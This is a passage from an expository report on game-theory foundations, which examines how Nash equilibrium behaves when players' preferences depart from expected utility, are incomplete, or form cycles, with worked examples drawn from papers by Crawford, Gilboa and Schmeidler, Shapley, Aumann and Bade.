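With either set of payoffs, Top is a best reply if Bob chooses Left with probability at least ⅔, Middle is a best reply if the probability is at most ⅓, and Bottom is a best reply in between. But we can't get the altered payoffs by rescaling the originals and adding amounts that depend on Bob's action. Top and Bottom have the same payoffs as before, so the scaling factor would have to be 1 and the added amounts 0, which would leave Middle's payoffs unchanged too. The change doesn't affect Ann's best replies because Bottom is better than both Top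 and Middle whenever those two are equally good, so how she compares them never matters.

There is probably no quick way to recognise all such cases. Tewolde and Conitzer show that a fast method for deciding whether two three-player games have the same best replies would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But it is easy to check whether two games differ only by rescaling payoffs and adding amounts that depend on the other players' actions.

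### What cardinal utilities measure

Conitzer gives the example of students choosing between a safe project, which is sure to get a B, and a risky one, which will get either an A or a C. They all prefer an A to a B and a B to a C. One student needs at least a B to stay in her program, and her utilities for an A, a B and a C are 1, 0.99 and 0. Another is applying to a program that requires straight As, and his utilities are 1, 0.01 and 0. She should choose the risky project only if the chance of an A is above 99%, but he should choose it if the chance is above 1%.

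The gaps between these utilities need not measure strength of feeling. The first student may like a B almost as much as an A, but another student could have the same utilities because she hates gambling with her grades.

Suppose we could measure satisfaction, and two people each get 100 units from an A, 50 from a B and 0 from a C. The first ranks lotteries by average satisfaction, so her utility for a B is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second ranks them by the average square root of satisfaction. The square roots are 10, 7.07 and 0, so her utility for a B is about 0.71 on the same scale. Both people satisfy all four axioms, but the second person's utility for a B is closer to her utility for an A than for a C, even though her satisfaction with a B is halfway between her satisfaction with the other two.

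Inferring strength of feeling from utilities requires assuming that people care only about average satisfaction when they take risks. The axioms don't imply this, and equilibrium theory doesn't need it. If two people would each give up (B, B) for a ½ chance of (C, C) but no less, replacing one with the other as a player in the coordination game doesn't change its equilibria, however differently they feel about the outcomes.

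### Why an indifferent player would mix

If Bob chooses B with probability ⅔ and Ann's p is ½, Ann is indifferent between B and C. By independence, she is indifferent among all mixtures of them, so she has no reason to choose B with probability ⅔ rather than always or never. But if she chose B with any other probability, Bob would no longer be indifferent, and their strategies would no longer form an equilibrium.

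Osborne and Rubinstein disagree about how serious this is, and their textbook gives both opinions. Rubinstein thinks people usually randomise to influence others, which the equilibrium doesn't capture. Tax authorities, for example, audit at random and want taxpayers to know it, so they are not indifferent about whether to audit. Rubinstein would model them as announcing a probability first. Osborne replies that the probability of an audit is the same if both sides choose simultaneously. He also points out that in strictly competitive games a player can have a positive reason to mix. In Matching Pennies, a player who shows Head with probability ½ is guaranteed an even chance of winning, and no other strategy guarantees as much.

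This reason doesn't apply to the coordination game, but there we can interpret the probabilities as shares of a population, as Osborne does. If two thirds of people always choose B and the rest always choose C, both actions do equally well, so nobody wants to change. We then no longer need to explain why an individual would mix in the right proportions.

We still need to explain why the shares would stay at ⅔ and ⅓. If slightly more than two thirds of the population choose B, then B becomes the better action, and its advantage grows as more people switch to it. If slightly fewer choose B, the same happens with C. The population could remain at the mixed equilibrium, but we expect a small disturbance to send it to (B, B) or (C, C). The population reading therefore resolves the worry about indifference but gives us little reason to expect this particular equilibrium.

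John Harsanyi suggested another answer in 1973, which is that people's preferences vary slightly from one occasion to the next. Suppose that in the coordination game with payoffs of 1 and 2, each player also gets a small bonus from choosing B, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 and is known only to that player. Each player then almost always strictly prefers one of the actions. In one equilibrium, each player chooses B whenever their bonus is above about −0.036, which happens 67.9% of the time. If the bonus is between −0.01 and 0.01 instead, they choose B 66.8% of the time, and the figure approaches ⅔ as the range shrinks. Harsanyi proved that in almost every game, almost every mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria like this, in which nobody tries to randomise.

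One can also interpret Ann's mixed strategy as Bob's belief about her. Ann chooses an action, and Bob thinks she will choose B with probability ⅔. In equilibrium, each action that Bob thinks she might choose must be a best reply to what she believes about him. This makes it less surprising that "Ann's" probability depends on Bob's preferences, because it is the belief that would make him willing to choose either action. We still haven't explained why he would hold exactly that belief, and with three or more players, everyone else must also have the same belief about Ann. But Ann no longer has to choose a lottery for its own sake, so we need to know only how she ranks her own actions, given what she believes about Bob.

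## Preferences given a belief about the other players

If Ann's opponent isn't tossing a coin, the probabilities in her decision are her own judgements about what he will do. The standard theory for such cases is Savage's, which starts from her preferences between acts. An act assigns an outcome to every state of the world, such as a dry picnic if it doesn't rain and a wet one if it does. Savage assumed that a person can rank all such acts, including ones nobody would ever offer her.

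To apply this to a game, we treat Bob's possible actions as the states. The coordination game then has two states and four outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 acts. Only two of them, choosing B and choosing C, are open to Ann. Two more would be open to her if she could see Bob's choice first, since she could then copy him or do the opposite. The other 12 are contradictory because they lead to an outcome in which Bob plays a different action from the one he chose, such as (C, C) when he has chosen B. In a three-by-three game, only three of the 729 acts are open to a player.

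The contradictions disappear if the outcomes are just sums of money, because the acts are then bets on what Bob will do. But Ann may not feel the same about $5 she won in a bet and $5 she got because Bob trusted her.

### Mariotti's conflict

Another difficulty is that Bob, unlike the weather, thinks about what Ann will do. Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality*, proves that two of Savage's less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, are incompatible with some elementary principles of game theory. Ordering requires preferences between acts to be complete and transitive. Dominance requires that an act that does better in every state be preferred.

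The following example shows how such a conflict can arise. Ann cares only about money, and the table gives her winnings from three actions.

| Ann's winnings | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | $2 | $1 |
| **b** | $1 | $3 |
| **c** | $3 | $2 |

Bob prefers L if Ann chooses a, prefers R if she chooses c, and is indifferent if she chooses b. If Ann can choose only a or b, L is never worse for Bob than R and may be better, so she expects L and chooses a. If she can choose only b or c, she expects R by the same reasoning and chooses b. If she can choose only a or c, she chooses c, which is better for her whatever Bob does. She therefore chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. Each choice is sensible, but no transitive ranking of the three acts is consistent with all three choices.

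Ann's tastes stay the same throughout, but Bob's behaviour changes because he responds to the actions she has available. Savage's theory relies on the likelihood of each state not depending on which acts are available. For example, adding a picnic to someone's options doesn't make rain more likely. Mariotti argues that the fault lies in the framework of states and acts, not in a particular axiom.

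One reply is to redescribe the acts, as with Hausman's Jack, so that "a when the alternative is b" is a separate act, but this leaves us with hardly any acts to compare. A better reply is to keep the game fixed and imagine an outsider with Ann's tastes and information who bets on Bob's choice. Bob knows nothing of the bets, so they can't affect what he does, and the outsider can rank as many of them as Savage requires. This gives us Ann's probabilities for that game. It doesn't tell us how she feels about outcomes that only a player in the game can have. (Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, would reject both replies, because he doubts that uncertainty about a strategic opponent can be turned into uncertainty about a state at all.)

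The conflict also disappears if we ask for Ann's ranking separately for each belief about Bob. She ranks the actions c, a, b if she is sure Bob will play L and b, c, a if she is sure he will play R, and neither ranking contains a cycle.

### A ranking for every belief

*A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2001) starts from a player's rankings of her own actions, one for each probability distribution over what the others might do. She never has to compare acts that the game doesn't offer. Each ranking is made under a specified belief, so we don't need to work out her beliefs from her preferences.

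They assume four things about the rankings:

- Order. For each belief, the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Combination. If a is at least as good as b under two beliefs, it is at least as good under any average of them. If it is strictly better under one of the two, it is strictly better under the average.
- Continuity. If a is strictly better than b under some belief, it is still better after a small enough shift towards any other belief.
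- Diversity. For any strict ordering of up to four actions, there is a belief under which the player ranks them in that order.

Combination does much the same work here as independence does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but it applies only to uncertainty about the other players. Given the four axioms, there is a table U, with a number for each combination of the player's action and the others' actions, such that she weakly prefers a to b under a belief β exactly when

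the sum over s of β(s) × U(a, s) ≥ the sum over s of β(s) × U(b, s),

where s runs over the others' possible actions.

Suppose Ann is playing the coordination game and we ask what she would do at various chances of Bob choosing B. At 50% she would choose C, and at 80% she would choose B. With more questions we find that her ranking flips at ⅔. Let g be how much better B is than C when Bob chooses B, and h how much better C is than B when Bob chooses C. At the flip the two must balance:

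⅔ × g = ⅓ × h, so h = 2g.

If we set g to 1 and assign a payoff of 0 to the worse action in each column, we get back the payoffs 1 and 2 from the original table. If her ranking had flipped at 9/10 instead, h would have been 9g.

The numbers are almost unique. We can still multiply the whole table by a positive number and add any amount to a column, two changes that Tewolde and Conitzer found don't affect the equilibria. If we add 5 to the column in which Bob chooses C, Ann gets 5 for the mismatch in that column and 1 for (B, B). This doesn't mean that she prefers the mismatch, because numbers in different columns are not comparable.

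In a two-by-two game, we can find the mixed equilibrium without the table. If Ann's ranking of her two actions flips when the chance of Bob choosing B is ⅔, and Bob's flips when the chance of Ann choosing B is 9/10, then in the mixed equilibrium Bob chooses B with probability ⅔ and Ann with probability 9/10.

Gilboa and Schmeidler see another advantage in deriving the numbers inside the game. A utility function measured elsewhere, say from Ann's choices between lottery tickets, may leave out how she feels about getting an outcome in this game. Their table includes any pride, spite or gratitude that affects her ranking.

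*Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea, 2025) gives an example in which your preferences depend on what another player would have done. You are arguing with your friend Barbara and decide to leave the room. You might slam the door if you think she would have started shouting had you stayed, and close it quietly if you think she wouldn't have. Barbara does nothing after you leave, so slamming the door leads to the same events whichever she planned. A table of utilities with a column for each of her plans can still give "leave and slam the door" two different numbers, which a payoff function defined only on what actually happens can't do.

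### Where diversity fails

Diversity is by far the most demanding of the four axioms. It fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because no belief would make a suspect prefer Quiet to Fink.

Diversity also fails in some games where every action is sometimes best. Suppose Ann can stay home instead of choosing B or C, and that staying home is worth 0.8 to her whatever Bob does. She prefers staying home to C when the chance of Bob choosing B is above 0.6, B to C when it is above ⅔, and B to staying home when it is above 0.8. Staying home is never her worst option, so two of the six possible orderings never occur. If the opponent has only two actions, a player with three can never satisfy diversity. Her beliefs lie on a line, her preference between any two actions can reverse at most once along it, and three reversals produce at most four orderings.

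Ann's rankings in this example are consistent with expected utility, so the axiom excludes players it should include. Perea (2025), in *Expected utility as an expression of linear preference intensity*, replaces it with two axioms, one about three actions and one about four. Both are based on the idea that the strength of a preference between two actions changes at a steady rate as the belief changes. In the coordination game, B's advantage over C is 3q − 2, where q is the probability that Bob chooses B, so it rises by 0.3 for every ten-percentage-point increase in q.

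Perea proves that if no action is weakly dominated, the new set of axioms holds exactly when an expected-utility table exists. This result covers Ann's option of staying home but still not the Prisoner's Dilemma. A suspect in that game does have such a table, but it is far from unique, because any numbers work as long as Fink has the higher one in each column. Any of these tables is enough to find the equilibrium.

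### Players who dislike randomising

So far Ann has ranked only her pure actions. If she can also choose between them by tossing a coin, we need to know how she ranks the resulting mixtures. Under independence, if she is indifferent between two lotteries, she is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of the two.

Many people violate independence. Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But the same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both, so by independence the preference shouldn't change.

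The direction of the violation matters for equilibrium. Someone with strictly quasiconvex preferences dislikes randomising. If she is indifferent between two different lotteries, she strictly prefers either one to any mixture of them. Someone with strictly quasiconcave preferences likes randomising and would strictly prefer any mixture to either lottery. The economist Mark Machina gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright.

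A dislike of mixing can be reasonable. Suppose you are indifferent between a holiday in the Bahamas and one in the Alps, but you have to pack before you find out which you will get. You might pay to avoid having a coin toss decide. David Kreps and Evan Porteus showed in the 1970s that even someone whose preferences satisfy expected utility will seem to dislike mixtures if we leave decisions like packing out of the model.

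Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, reviews the experiments. In the 1970s, Clyde Coombs and Lily Huang asked people to rank two lotteries and a mixture of them. Of the rankings, 45% violated expected utility. Of these violations, 41% (about 18% of all rankings) showed a dislike of mixing, and the rest showed a liking for it. Three studies from the late 1980s found the violations divided about equally between the two. So it would be unwise to assume that players never dislike mixing, or that they all like it.

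### A game without a Nash equilibrium

Every finite game still has a Nash equilibrium if all the players like mixing or don't mind it. This follows from a theorem of Debreu's that requires convex upper sets. If even one player dislikes mixing, there may be no equilibrium. In a game from Crawford, to which this report adds the amounts, Bob pays Ann a sum that depends on what they both choose.

| Bob's payment to Ann | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
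|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Left** | $20 | $0 |
| **Ann: Right** | $0 | $10 |

As in Matching Pennies, for every pair of pure actions one player wants to switch, so there is no pure equilibrium. There is also no equilibrium in which only one player randomises, because the best reply to a pure action in this game is a pure action. Both players must therefore mix in any equilibrium.

Suppose Ann values a lottery at twice her chance of $20, plus her chance of $10, minus the product of the two chances. The last term is her dislike of not knowing which prize she is playing for. If Bob chooses Left with probability ⅓, then Left gives her a ⅓ chance of $20 and Right gives her a ⅔ chance of $10. Each is worth ⅔ to her. If she tosses a fair coin between them, she has a ⅙ chance of $20 and a ⅓ chance of $10, which is worth

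2 × ⅙ + ⅓ − ⅙ × ⅓ = 11/18, or about 0.61.

So Ann won't toss the coin, and any other mixture is also worse for her than a pure action. Against any other mixture of Bob's, one of her actions is better. Ann therefore never mixes, and the game has no Nash equilibrium.

The argument works for anyone who strictly dislikes mixing different lotteries and prefers a better chance of more money, whether or not their preferences follow this formula. It also requires the two prizes to be different. If both were $10, the game would be Matching Pennies, and if Bob mixed evenly, Ann would have a 50% chance of $10 whatever she did. Mixing would not change her lottery, so she would have no reason to avoid it, and the usual equilibrium would still exist. Crawford concludes from a result by von Neumann and Morgenstern that such exceptions are extremely rare.

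### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford thinks the fault is in Nash's definition, which requires Ann to be as uncertain about her own action in a mixed equilibrium as Bob is. She is no worse off for this if her preferences satisfy independence, but there is no good reason to require it of someone who would rather choose an action than randomize.

His alternative, equilibrium in beliefs, defines Ann's mixed strategy as Bob's belief about what she will do. Each player's belief must be a probability distribution over the other's best replies, and Ann can choose any of her best replies.

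In the game above, suppose Bob wants to minimise his average loss. He is indifferent if he thinks Ann will choose Left with probability ⅓, since he then expects to lose $6.67 either way. Ann is indifferent if she thinks the same about him. These beliefs form an equilibrium in beliefs, although Ann knows what she will do. Crawford points out that this answers a familiar complaint about mixed strategies, that "businessmen don't randomize".

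If nobody dislikes mixing, the equilibria in beliefs are the same as the Nash equilibria. Even if some players do, every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs, provided that preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous. Crawford proves this by replacing each player with an imaginary one who is more tolerant of mixing. Whenever the real Ann finds several strategies at least as good as some standard, the imaginary Ann finds every mixture of them at least as good too. The imaginary players' preferences therefore have convex upper sets, so they have an equilibrium by Debreu's theorem. Any mixture the imaginary Ann uses in that equilibrium is an average of strategies that the real Ann considers best, so it can serve as Bob's belief about her.

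Some familiar results also hold. If the players dislike mixing and only Ann's prize for matching on Left goes up, the equilibrium belief about Bob changes but the belief about Ann does not, just as when Ann's utilities changed in the coordination game. If the players like mixing, however, a change in a prize can move beliefs in the opposite direction from what expected utility theory predicts.

In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger gave a reason why the beliefs should be in equilibrium when players have expected utility, and Volij (1996), in *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence*, extended it to a large class of other preferences. In the two-player case, suppose Bob knows Ann's preferences, knows what she believes about him, and knows that she will choose a best reply. These are strong assumptions, but they imply that he gives positive probability only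 to her best replies, which is all the definition requires. The argument doesn't use expected utility.

### When the randomness resolves

Ann's dislike of the coin toss also depends on how she thinks about it. In the calculation above, she multiplied her own probabilities by Bob's and looked only at her overall chance of each prize. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, consider players who instead see a game as a two-stage lottery. They assume a player works backwards, replacing each second-stage lottery with the sum of money she finds equally good.

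In one example, a player values a lottery at the average of the worst half of its outcomes. Suppose Ann values lotteries this way and faces the following choice.

| Ann's winnings | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | $0 | $90 |
| **Safe** | $30 | $30 |

If Bob chooses Right with probability ⅔, the worst half of Risky is made up of a ⅓ chance of $0 and a ⅙ chance of $90, which averages $30. Risky and Safe are equally good. The value of a fair coin toss between them depends on the order in which Ann pictures events:

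- If she pictures her coin landing first, she ends up with something worth $30 either way, so the toss is worth $30.
- If she multiplies the probabilities, she has a ⅙ chance of $0, a ½ chance of $30 and a ⅓ chance of $90. The worst half averages $20.
- If she pictures Bob choosing first, then after Left she faces an even chance of $0 or $30, which is worth nothing to her, and after Right an even chance of $30 or $90, which is worth $30. A ⅓ chance of nothing and a ⅔ chance of $30 is worth $10.

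If Bob is an expected-utility player who prefers Left when Ann chooses Risky and Right when she chooses Safe, the game has no pure equilibrium. If Ann pictures her own coin being tossed first, she is willing to mix, and the game has a mixed equilibrium. On either of the other two views she never mixes, so the game has no equilibrium.

Dekel and colleagues prove that a two-player game always has a Nash equilibrium if the players have continuous preferences, picture their own coin toss as coming first, and work backwards in the way described. This is because any mixture of two actions worth the same sum is also worth that sum. If players instead picture the opponent moving first, mixtures of best replies are always best replies only under expected utility, so the usual proof of existence fails for other preferences. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether existence itself requires expected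 utility in that case. They also show that the two views lead to the same equilibria in every game only if the players have expected-utility preferences, which make it unnecessary to ask how the players picture the game.

A player who prefers to mix may not want to act on the result of her coin toss. In Machina's example, a mother would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it to either her daughter or her son. Once her daughter wins the toss, the mother can again choose between the daughter, the son and another toss. If she applies the same preferences each time, she will toss forever. Machina answers that she can take into account that her son has already had his chance. Dekel and colleagues show that this restores consistency but conflicts with backward induction, since a player's preferences late in a game then depend on risks she no longer faces. Players who dislike mixing don't have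 this problem because they wouldn't choose to toss a coin in the first place.

### Players without a single belief

The approaches so far assume that players have definite probabilities in mind. Larry Epstein dropped this assumption in 1997 and extended equilibrium to a broad class of preferences over acts. He described Bob's view of Ann by Bob's ranking of acts whose outcomes depend on her choice, rather than by a probability distribution. The equilibrium condition can then be stated without probabilities or utilities. In outline, it requires Bob to treat any action that is not a best reply for Ann as something that won't happen, so that he doesn't care what an act would give him if she took that action.

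Such an approach can accommodate a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989, in which cautious players have a range of probabilities and judge each action by its worst expected payoff. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of Bob choosing B in the coordination game is between 50% and 75%. If she chooses B, the worst case is a 50% chance that Bob does too, which gives an expected payoff of 0.5. If she chooses C, the worst case is a 75% chance that Bob chooses B, which gives 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Both actions are best replies, so Bob can reasonably think that Ann might choose either. If he has the same range of probabilities about her, their beliefs are in equilibrium.

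Many other ranges of probabilities are also equilibria. If the bottom of the range is x, the two actions are equally good when the top is 1 − x/2. At one extreme is the usual mixed equilibrium, with a single probability of ⅔. At the other, each player thinks that any probability from 0 to 1 is possible. The predictions are less definite because the theory assumes less about the players.

The order in which Ann pictures her coin toss and Bob's choice matters here too. If she chooses B with probability ⅔, her expected payoff is ⅔ whether Bob chooses B or C, which is more than the 0.5 she gets from either action alone. So if she pictures Bob choosing first, she has a reason to randomise. If she pictures her coin landing first, it only decides which of two actions worth 0.5 she takes, so she gains nothing by randomising.

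We can also describe Ann by weights that add up to less than one, such as 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. The remaining 0.25 goes to whichever is worse for her. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang defined equilibrium for players like this in 1994. Rothe defines a similar equilibrium in which the missing weight can reflect doubts about whether the other player is rational. In games where players move in turn, the predictions of Rothe's equilibrium can differ fundamentally from those of backward induction.

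Recent work has concentrated on such games, where a player may want to abandon her plan halfway through. Ellis (2018), in *On dynamic consistency in ambiguous games*, studies players who each have private information and may be averse to unknown probabilities. If they stick to their plans and care only about outcomes that are still possible, they act as if they had expected utility preferences when facing uncertainty about each other's information. This suggests that games, unlike single decisions, allow few alternatives to expected utility. Perea (2025), in *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility*, allows more alternatives by starting from a ranking for every belief, as Gilboa and Schmeidler do. Conditions much weaker than expected utility are then enough for players to stick to their plans.

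When an expected-utility player makes her plans, she ignores events to which she gives probability zero, so her plans can't reveal what she would believe if one of them happened. Yet what Ann would believe after a move she had ruled out can determine how Bob plays. In *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, Siniscalchi (2026) identifies the smallest departure from expected utility that allows us to infer such beliefs from a player's choices.

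## Players who cannot rank every outcome or who rank in cycles

So far, every player has been able to compare any two options. Suppose instead that Ann, the only player in a game, is choosing between two flats. One scores 1 for light and 0 for quiet, written (1, 0), and the other scores (0, 1). She weakly prefers one flat to another only if it scores at least as high on both criteria, so she weakly prefers neither of these two to the other.

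Whether it is an equilibrium for Ann to take the light flat depends on which of two definitions we use. The first requires that no player strictly prefers an alternative to what she is doing. Either flat meets this condition, so the game has two equilibria. The second requires each player to weakly prefer what she is doing to every alternative. Ann cannot rank the flats, so she weakly prefers neither to the other, and the game has no equilibrium. The definitions agree when preferences are complete, because then someone who doesn't strictly prefer b to a must weakly prefer a to b.

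Work on incomplete preferences mostly uses the first definition, and we will too. Under the second, there would often be no equilibrium, even though Ann must still choose a flat. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) also defines a "strict" equilibrium, in which no alternative is at least as good as what the player is doing. With complete preferences, this means that each player has a single best reply. But Ann cannot compare her flats, so each one is a strict equilibrium, and the word "strict" is misleading here.

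Ann's indecision is different from indifference, which we can show by improving one option slightly. Suppose the landlord of the light flat puts in a skylight, which raises its score to (1.2, 0). If Ann had been indifferent, she would now strictly prefer the light flat. But she still can't choose, because the other flat is still quieter.

The test assumes that indifference is transitive. Basu and Pattanaik (2018), in *Nash equilibria of games when players' preferences are quasi-transitive*, point out that most of us are indifferent between k and k + 1 grains of sugar in our coffee, for any k, but not between no sugar and a spoonful. Suppose Bob likes his coffee sweet but notices only differences of ten grains or more. He is indifferent between a cup with 100 grains and one with 106. If we add 12 grains to the first cup, he prefers it to the original but is still indifferent between it and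 the cup with 106. He fails the test even though he can compare every pair of cups. A large enough improvement would make Bob prefer the first cup to the second, but Ann might remain undecided however much light we added.

### Ships and aircraft

Games whose players cannot rank every outcome first came up in military research. According to Fred Rigby's note in Shapley and Rigby (1959), *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, an operations research group was studying combat in which each side needed to move its forces and stop the other from moving. In an earlier version with the same title, Shapley (1956) considered two opponents whose payoffs are amounts of several things of unknown relative value, such as men, ships and money.

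For example, suppose Ann can attack Bob's harbour or his airfield, and Bob can defend only one of them.

| Bob's losses | Bob defends harbour | Bob defends airfield |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann attacks harbour** | nothing | 1 ship |
| **Ann attacks airfield** | 1 aircraft | nothing |

Ann wants Bob to lose as much as possible and Bob wants to lose as little as possible, but neither can say how many ships an aircraft is worth. Like Shapley's players, they judge mixed strategies by the average number of ships and aircraft lost. There is no pure equilibrium, for the same reason as in Matching Pennies, but every pair of strategies in which both players randomise is an equilibrium. If Ann attacked the harbour more often, she would destroy more ships and fewer aircraft, and she doesn't know whether that would be an improvement. Bob would face the same trade-off if he changed his strategy.

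To find the equilibria of these games, we can choose positive weights on the components for Ann and for Bob, add up each player's payoffs using those weights, and find the Nash equilibria of the resulting game. Shapley proved that varying the weights gives every equilibrium of the original game and nothing else. The two players' weights can differ, so the weighted game need not be zero-sum. Suppose an aircraft is worth r ships to Ann and s ships to Bob. Then Ann attacks the harbour with probability s/(1 + s) and Bob defends it with probability 1/(1 + r). By choosing r and s, we can get any pair of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

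Weighting leads only to equilibria because if Ann could get at least as much of every component and more of at least one, her weighted total would go up. The other half of the proof uses geometry. The averages that Ann can reach by mixing her actions form a convex region with flat sides. If no point in the region is better than a given one, we can draw a line (or, with more components, a plane) through the given point with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the weights.

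Shapley also considered a weaker kind of equilibrium, which requires only that no player can get more of every component at once. Some of the weights can then be zero. In our example, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium of this kind, including the pure ones. If Ann attacks the undefended harbour, Bob could save the ship by defending it, but he wouldn't save any more aircraft. Shapley and Rigby observe in Rigby's note that the two kinds of equilibrium usually differ only at the boundary of the set, as they do here, though there are exceptions.

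### Aumann's case against completeness

Shapley's players lacked information about what things were worth. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, argued that a rational person need not have complete preferences. Real people violate the other axioms of utility theory too, but Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for ideal reasoning. Some choices are so hypothetical that nobody will ever face them, and others are so complex that a sensible person would rather not decide. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if the chances were swapped, yet be unwilling to name the exact odds at which her preference would change.

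Aumann showed that much of the theory survives. If a person's preferences satisfy the remaining axioms, there is still a utility function whose expected value is higher for p than for q whenever she strictly prefers p to q. But we can no longer reason backwards from the numbers, because p may have the higher number when she has no preference. There can also be several such functions that differ by more than their unit and zero. (In a correction to the paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of its other theorems was false as stated. The theorem does hold if finitely many linear functions define the preferences.)

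We need a set of utility functions to recover the preferences themselves. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that, under the standard axioms other than completeness, there is a set of utility functions such that a person weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected value. We could describe Aumann's cocoa drinker with a set of functions that all give tea a utility of 1 and coffee 0, with one function for each value of cocoa from 0.4 to 0.6. She takes a lottery between tea and coffee over cocoa if the chance of tea is above 60%, takes the cocoa if it is below 40%, and cannot rank the two if it is in between.

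In the earlier coordination game, Bob was indifferent between (B, B) for certain and a chance p of (C, C), and Ann chose B with probability 1/(1 + p) in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose Bob can tell us only that p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Then he has no preference between his actions when Ann chooses B with a probability between 62.5% and 71.4%. If Ann is equally vague, any two probabilities in that range form an equilibrium. (B, B) and (C, C) are still equilibria.

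### Completing the preferences

Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, proved that the pattern in these examples holds generally. If we fill the gaps in each player's preferences to make them complete and transitive, without changing any preference she already has, every equilibrium of the completed game is also an equilibrium of the original. By filling the gaps in every possible way, we find all the equilibria of the original game.

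The first half of the theorem holds because completing a player's preferences never removes a strict preference, so if nobody wants to switch in the completed game, nobody wanted to switch in the original. For the second half, take any equilibrium of the original game and, for each player, rank it above every outcome she couldn't compare it with. Every outcome she could switch to was worse, equally good or not comparable, so she now prefers none of them to the equilibrium. We can then fill the remaining gaps in any consistent way. Different equilibria may need different completions. For example, the light flat and the quiet flat are each an equilibrium only if we rank that flat at least as high as the other.

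Bade also showed that weighted sums are enough if several concave payoff functions can describe the players' preferences. Concave roughly means that compromises do at least as well as the average of the extremes. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues give an example in which this condition fails. Against one of her opponent's actions, a player can choose among three actions that score (4, 4), (3, 6) and (6, 3) on two criteria. She prefers neither of the others to (4, 4), so it can be part of an equilibrium. But if the first criterion has weight w and the second 1 − w, the totals are 4, 6 − 3w and 3 + 3w. One of the last two is always at least 4.5, so no weights lead her to choose (4, 4).

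If she can also randomise, (4, 4) stops being an equilibrium choice, because picking one of the other two options with equal probability gives an average of (4.5, 4.5). With ordinary expected-utility preferences, a pure equilibrium always remains an equilibrium when players are allowed to randomise. Whether randomising should rule out (4, 4) here depends on what the scores mean. If they are quantities that accumulate over many rounds, the average is a good guide. It is a poor guide if the scores measure how light and how quiet a flat is and she wants both, because a coin toss between a dark flat and a noisy one never gives her a flat that is light and quiet.

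To find equilibria like (4, 4), Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues replace weighted sums with functions that compare each alternative with the profile we are checking. One such function scores an alternative by its smallest gain on any criterion. At (4, 4), switching to either of the other actions loses a point on one criterion and scores −1, while staying put scores 0, the highest score. This method finds every equilibrium without assuming concavity. However, the function changes with the profile, so it describes how a player sees one situation, not her preferences as a whole.

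### Whether so many equilibria are any use

A player who can compare fewer outcomes is less likely to have a switch that she strictly prefers, so incomplete preferences tend to produce many equilibria. In the game of ships and aircraft, the theory rules out only strategies that are completely predictable. A review of *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* calls the large number of equilibria a drawback of the approach, and says the usual ways of narrowing them down look less promising here than one would hope.

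The set of equilibria can still be informative. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues study a duopoly in which each firm's owners want profit and its managers want revenue. Suppose the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, as before, but each unit now costs 3 to make, and a firm changes its output only if one group gains and the other doesn't lose. Firm 1's profit is highest when it produces (9 − q₂)/2, and its revenue is highest at (12 − q₂)/2. Between these quantities, producing more raises revenue but lowers profit, so every quantity in this range is a best reply. There are infinitely many equilibria, and a firm's output can be anything from 2 to 5. But total output is always between 6 and 8, so the price is between 4 and 6. The firms would make the largest joint profit at a price of 7.5, so we can predict that competition will keep the price below that.

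Rigby also defended large sets of equilibria because they show which comparisons are worth making. If Ann and Bob agree that an aircraft is worth more than one ship but less than two, Ann must attack the harbour with a probability between ½ and ⅔, and Bob must defend it with a probability between ⅓ and ½. They have ruled out most of the equilibria without agreeing on an exact value. But a player who wants advice gets none beyond this, because her preferences give her no reason to favour one remaining strategy over another.

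### From indecision to cycles

If we treat a lack of preference as indifference, incomplete preferences become complete but stop being transitive. Ann is then "indifferent" between the quiet flat and the light one, with or without the skylight, but prefers to have the skylight. Like Bob's preferences about sugar, hers are now quasi-transitive, which means that strict preference is transitive but indifference need not be. Basu and Pattanaik give axioms that guarantee an equilibrium for players with such preferences.

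*Complementarity with incomplete preferences* uses the same translation to extend Milgrom and Shannon's theory, in which high actions by others make high actions more attractive to a player. Milgrom and Shannon's two conditions no longer guarantee an equilibrium when preferences are incomplete, so the paper adds a third, "monotone closure". Beyond these conditions, the theory requires only that a player's strict preferences never form a cycle.

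Cycles are a more serious problem. A political party that decides by a majority of its three factions may prefer policy x to y, y to z, and z to x. Whichever policy it chooses, it would rather have chosen another. So even if the party is the only player, the game has no equilibrium under either definition.

Shafer and Sonnenschein (1975), in *Equilibrium in abstract economies without ordered preferences*, proved that an equilibrium exists under conditions that rule out neither cycles nor gaps:

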